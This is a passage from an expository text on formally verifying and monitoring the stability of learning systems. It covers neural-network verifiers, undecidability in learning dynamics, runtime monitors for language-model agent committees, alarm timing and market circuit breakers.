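If a neural network chooses the actions, the inequalities are no longer polynomial. Li and colleagues explain how the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN checks them. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines and combines the lines into a guaranteed lower bound for the whole expression over a box of states. If that bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

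Neural networks often use the operation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs $v$ between −1 and 3, the straight line that bounds ReLU from above is $0.75v + 0.75$. At $v = 0$ this gives 0.75, but the true value is zero. Splitting the range at zero removes the error, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. Graphics processors can check tens of thousands of input boxes at once.

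The published examples are still small. Li and colleagues demonstrate the verifier on an oscillator with two state variables and discuss a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem for the same kind of drone, but replaces its equations with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof about the network applies to the drone only if someone bounds the difference between the two. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) worked with a pendulum and a path-tracking system, but left out a small area around the equilibrium where the function falls too slowly to verify. That omission matters for proving convergence, but not for proving that oscillation stays bounded.

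Splitting boxes takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the process and tests it on six systems, but says that large networked systems remain a fundamental challenge. These verifiers also check only controllers that have finished training. If the networks are still learning, their parameters are part of the state, which adds millions of variables for a modern network.

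### Questions that no method can always answer

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that no general method can answer certain questions about learners, however fast the computer. They constructed a game in which the replicator dynamic can simulate any computer program. The starting shares encode the program and its input, and play enters a particular set of states exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop, so no method can decide for every start in this game whether play will reach a given set.

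The proof combines two earlier results. The first is a system of polynomial equations on a 17-dimensional sphere that can simulate any program. The second is a way to embed polynomial systems in the replicator dynamic, with roughly one action for each distinct term. This gives an upper limit of about $10^{17}$ actions, which Andrade and colleagues think is far more than necessary.

So some limits are true but have no certificate of any kind that a computer can list and check. Otherwise we could settle every case by simulating play while searching for a certificate, because we would eventually find either a violation or a certificate. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

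The theorem doesn't prevent proofs for particular games, such as the rock-paper-scissors examples above. It also concerns behaviour over unlimited time. Multiplicative weights with a small enough step size can simulate any program for a fixed number of steps, but in 2022 it was an open question whether it can do so indefinitely.

Language-model agents have a more basic problem, which is that nobody has a usable $f$ for them. A committee's state includes the text of its discussion, and the next message may be a random sample. In principle, a verifier can treat a language model as a very large network, but a company that uses the model through a provider's server doesn't have the model's parameters. Any proof would also have to define the forbidden states in terms of text. Supervisors of such groups have to rely mostly on checks while the system runs.

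### Checks while the system runs

A runtime monitor reads the record as it grows and compares it with the requirement. How much it can establish depends on the wording:

| Requirement | Can a finite record prove a breach? | Can it prove success? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the good region within 100 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Always stay within the limits | Yes | No |
| Always return to the good region within $T$ | Yes, once $T$ has passed | No |
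| Eventually enter the good region and never leave | No | No |
| Keep the long-run average below a ceiling | No | No |

The last two requirements are poorly suited to monitoring, because whatever has been recorded so far, the system could still go on to meet or violate them. Adding a deadline, or averaging over a fixed window, makes a breach detectable.

Even a simple system can run for a long time without a breach and still breach its limit later. Under multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01, the population above can't breach its 15% floor in the first 10,000 steps, but it is certain to do so eventually. If 300 independent runs contain no breach, however, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a breach is below 1% per run, though only for runs of the same length, with starting points and conditions drawn in the same way.

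A supervisor can also estimate how fast small differences between runs grow, as Shimao and colleagues did for committees of language models. Their highest rate for the health scenario was 0.0947 per round, so the distance between runs doubled about every seven rounds. From such a rate, the supervisor can judge roughly how soon a forecast becomes useless. The estimate may not apply to runs that start from other conditions, because regular and chaotic paths can lie close together, as they do in Sato and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors.

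Responding to a monitor's alarm takes time. Under multiplicative weights with step size $\varepsilon$ and payoffs between −1 and 1, one step can shrink a share by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. If a halt takes $k$ steps to take effect, the alarm must sound when the share falls to $\ell e^{2\varepsilon k}$ to keep it from dropping below a floor $\ell$. With a floor of 15%, a step size of 0.01 and a delay of ten steps, the alarm must sound at 18.3%.

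Stock markets have the longest experience with automatic halts, and the evidence is mixed. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the main US stock-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But many individual stocks had no pause and kept falling, some to a cent a share. US regulators then introduced halts for individual stocks.

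China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. One common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before another halt could stop them from selling. In March 2020, a fall of 7% stopped trading across the US market on four days. The market closed below the halt level on three of those days and partly recovered on the fourth. None of these cases shows what would have happened without a halt.

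The 2010 pause probably helped because it gave buyers time to arrive. When a supervisor pauses a closed group of learning programs, no one new arrives. Under the replicator dynamic, the next move depends only on the current state, so after a pause the group continues along the same path. To alter that path, the supervisor has to change something during the pause, for example by restoring earlier strategies or reducing the step size. If a certificate exists, the supervisor can restart the group from a state inside the certified region. A single reading of the state is then enough to guarantee the limits for as long as the learning rule and payoffs stay the same.
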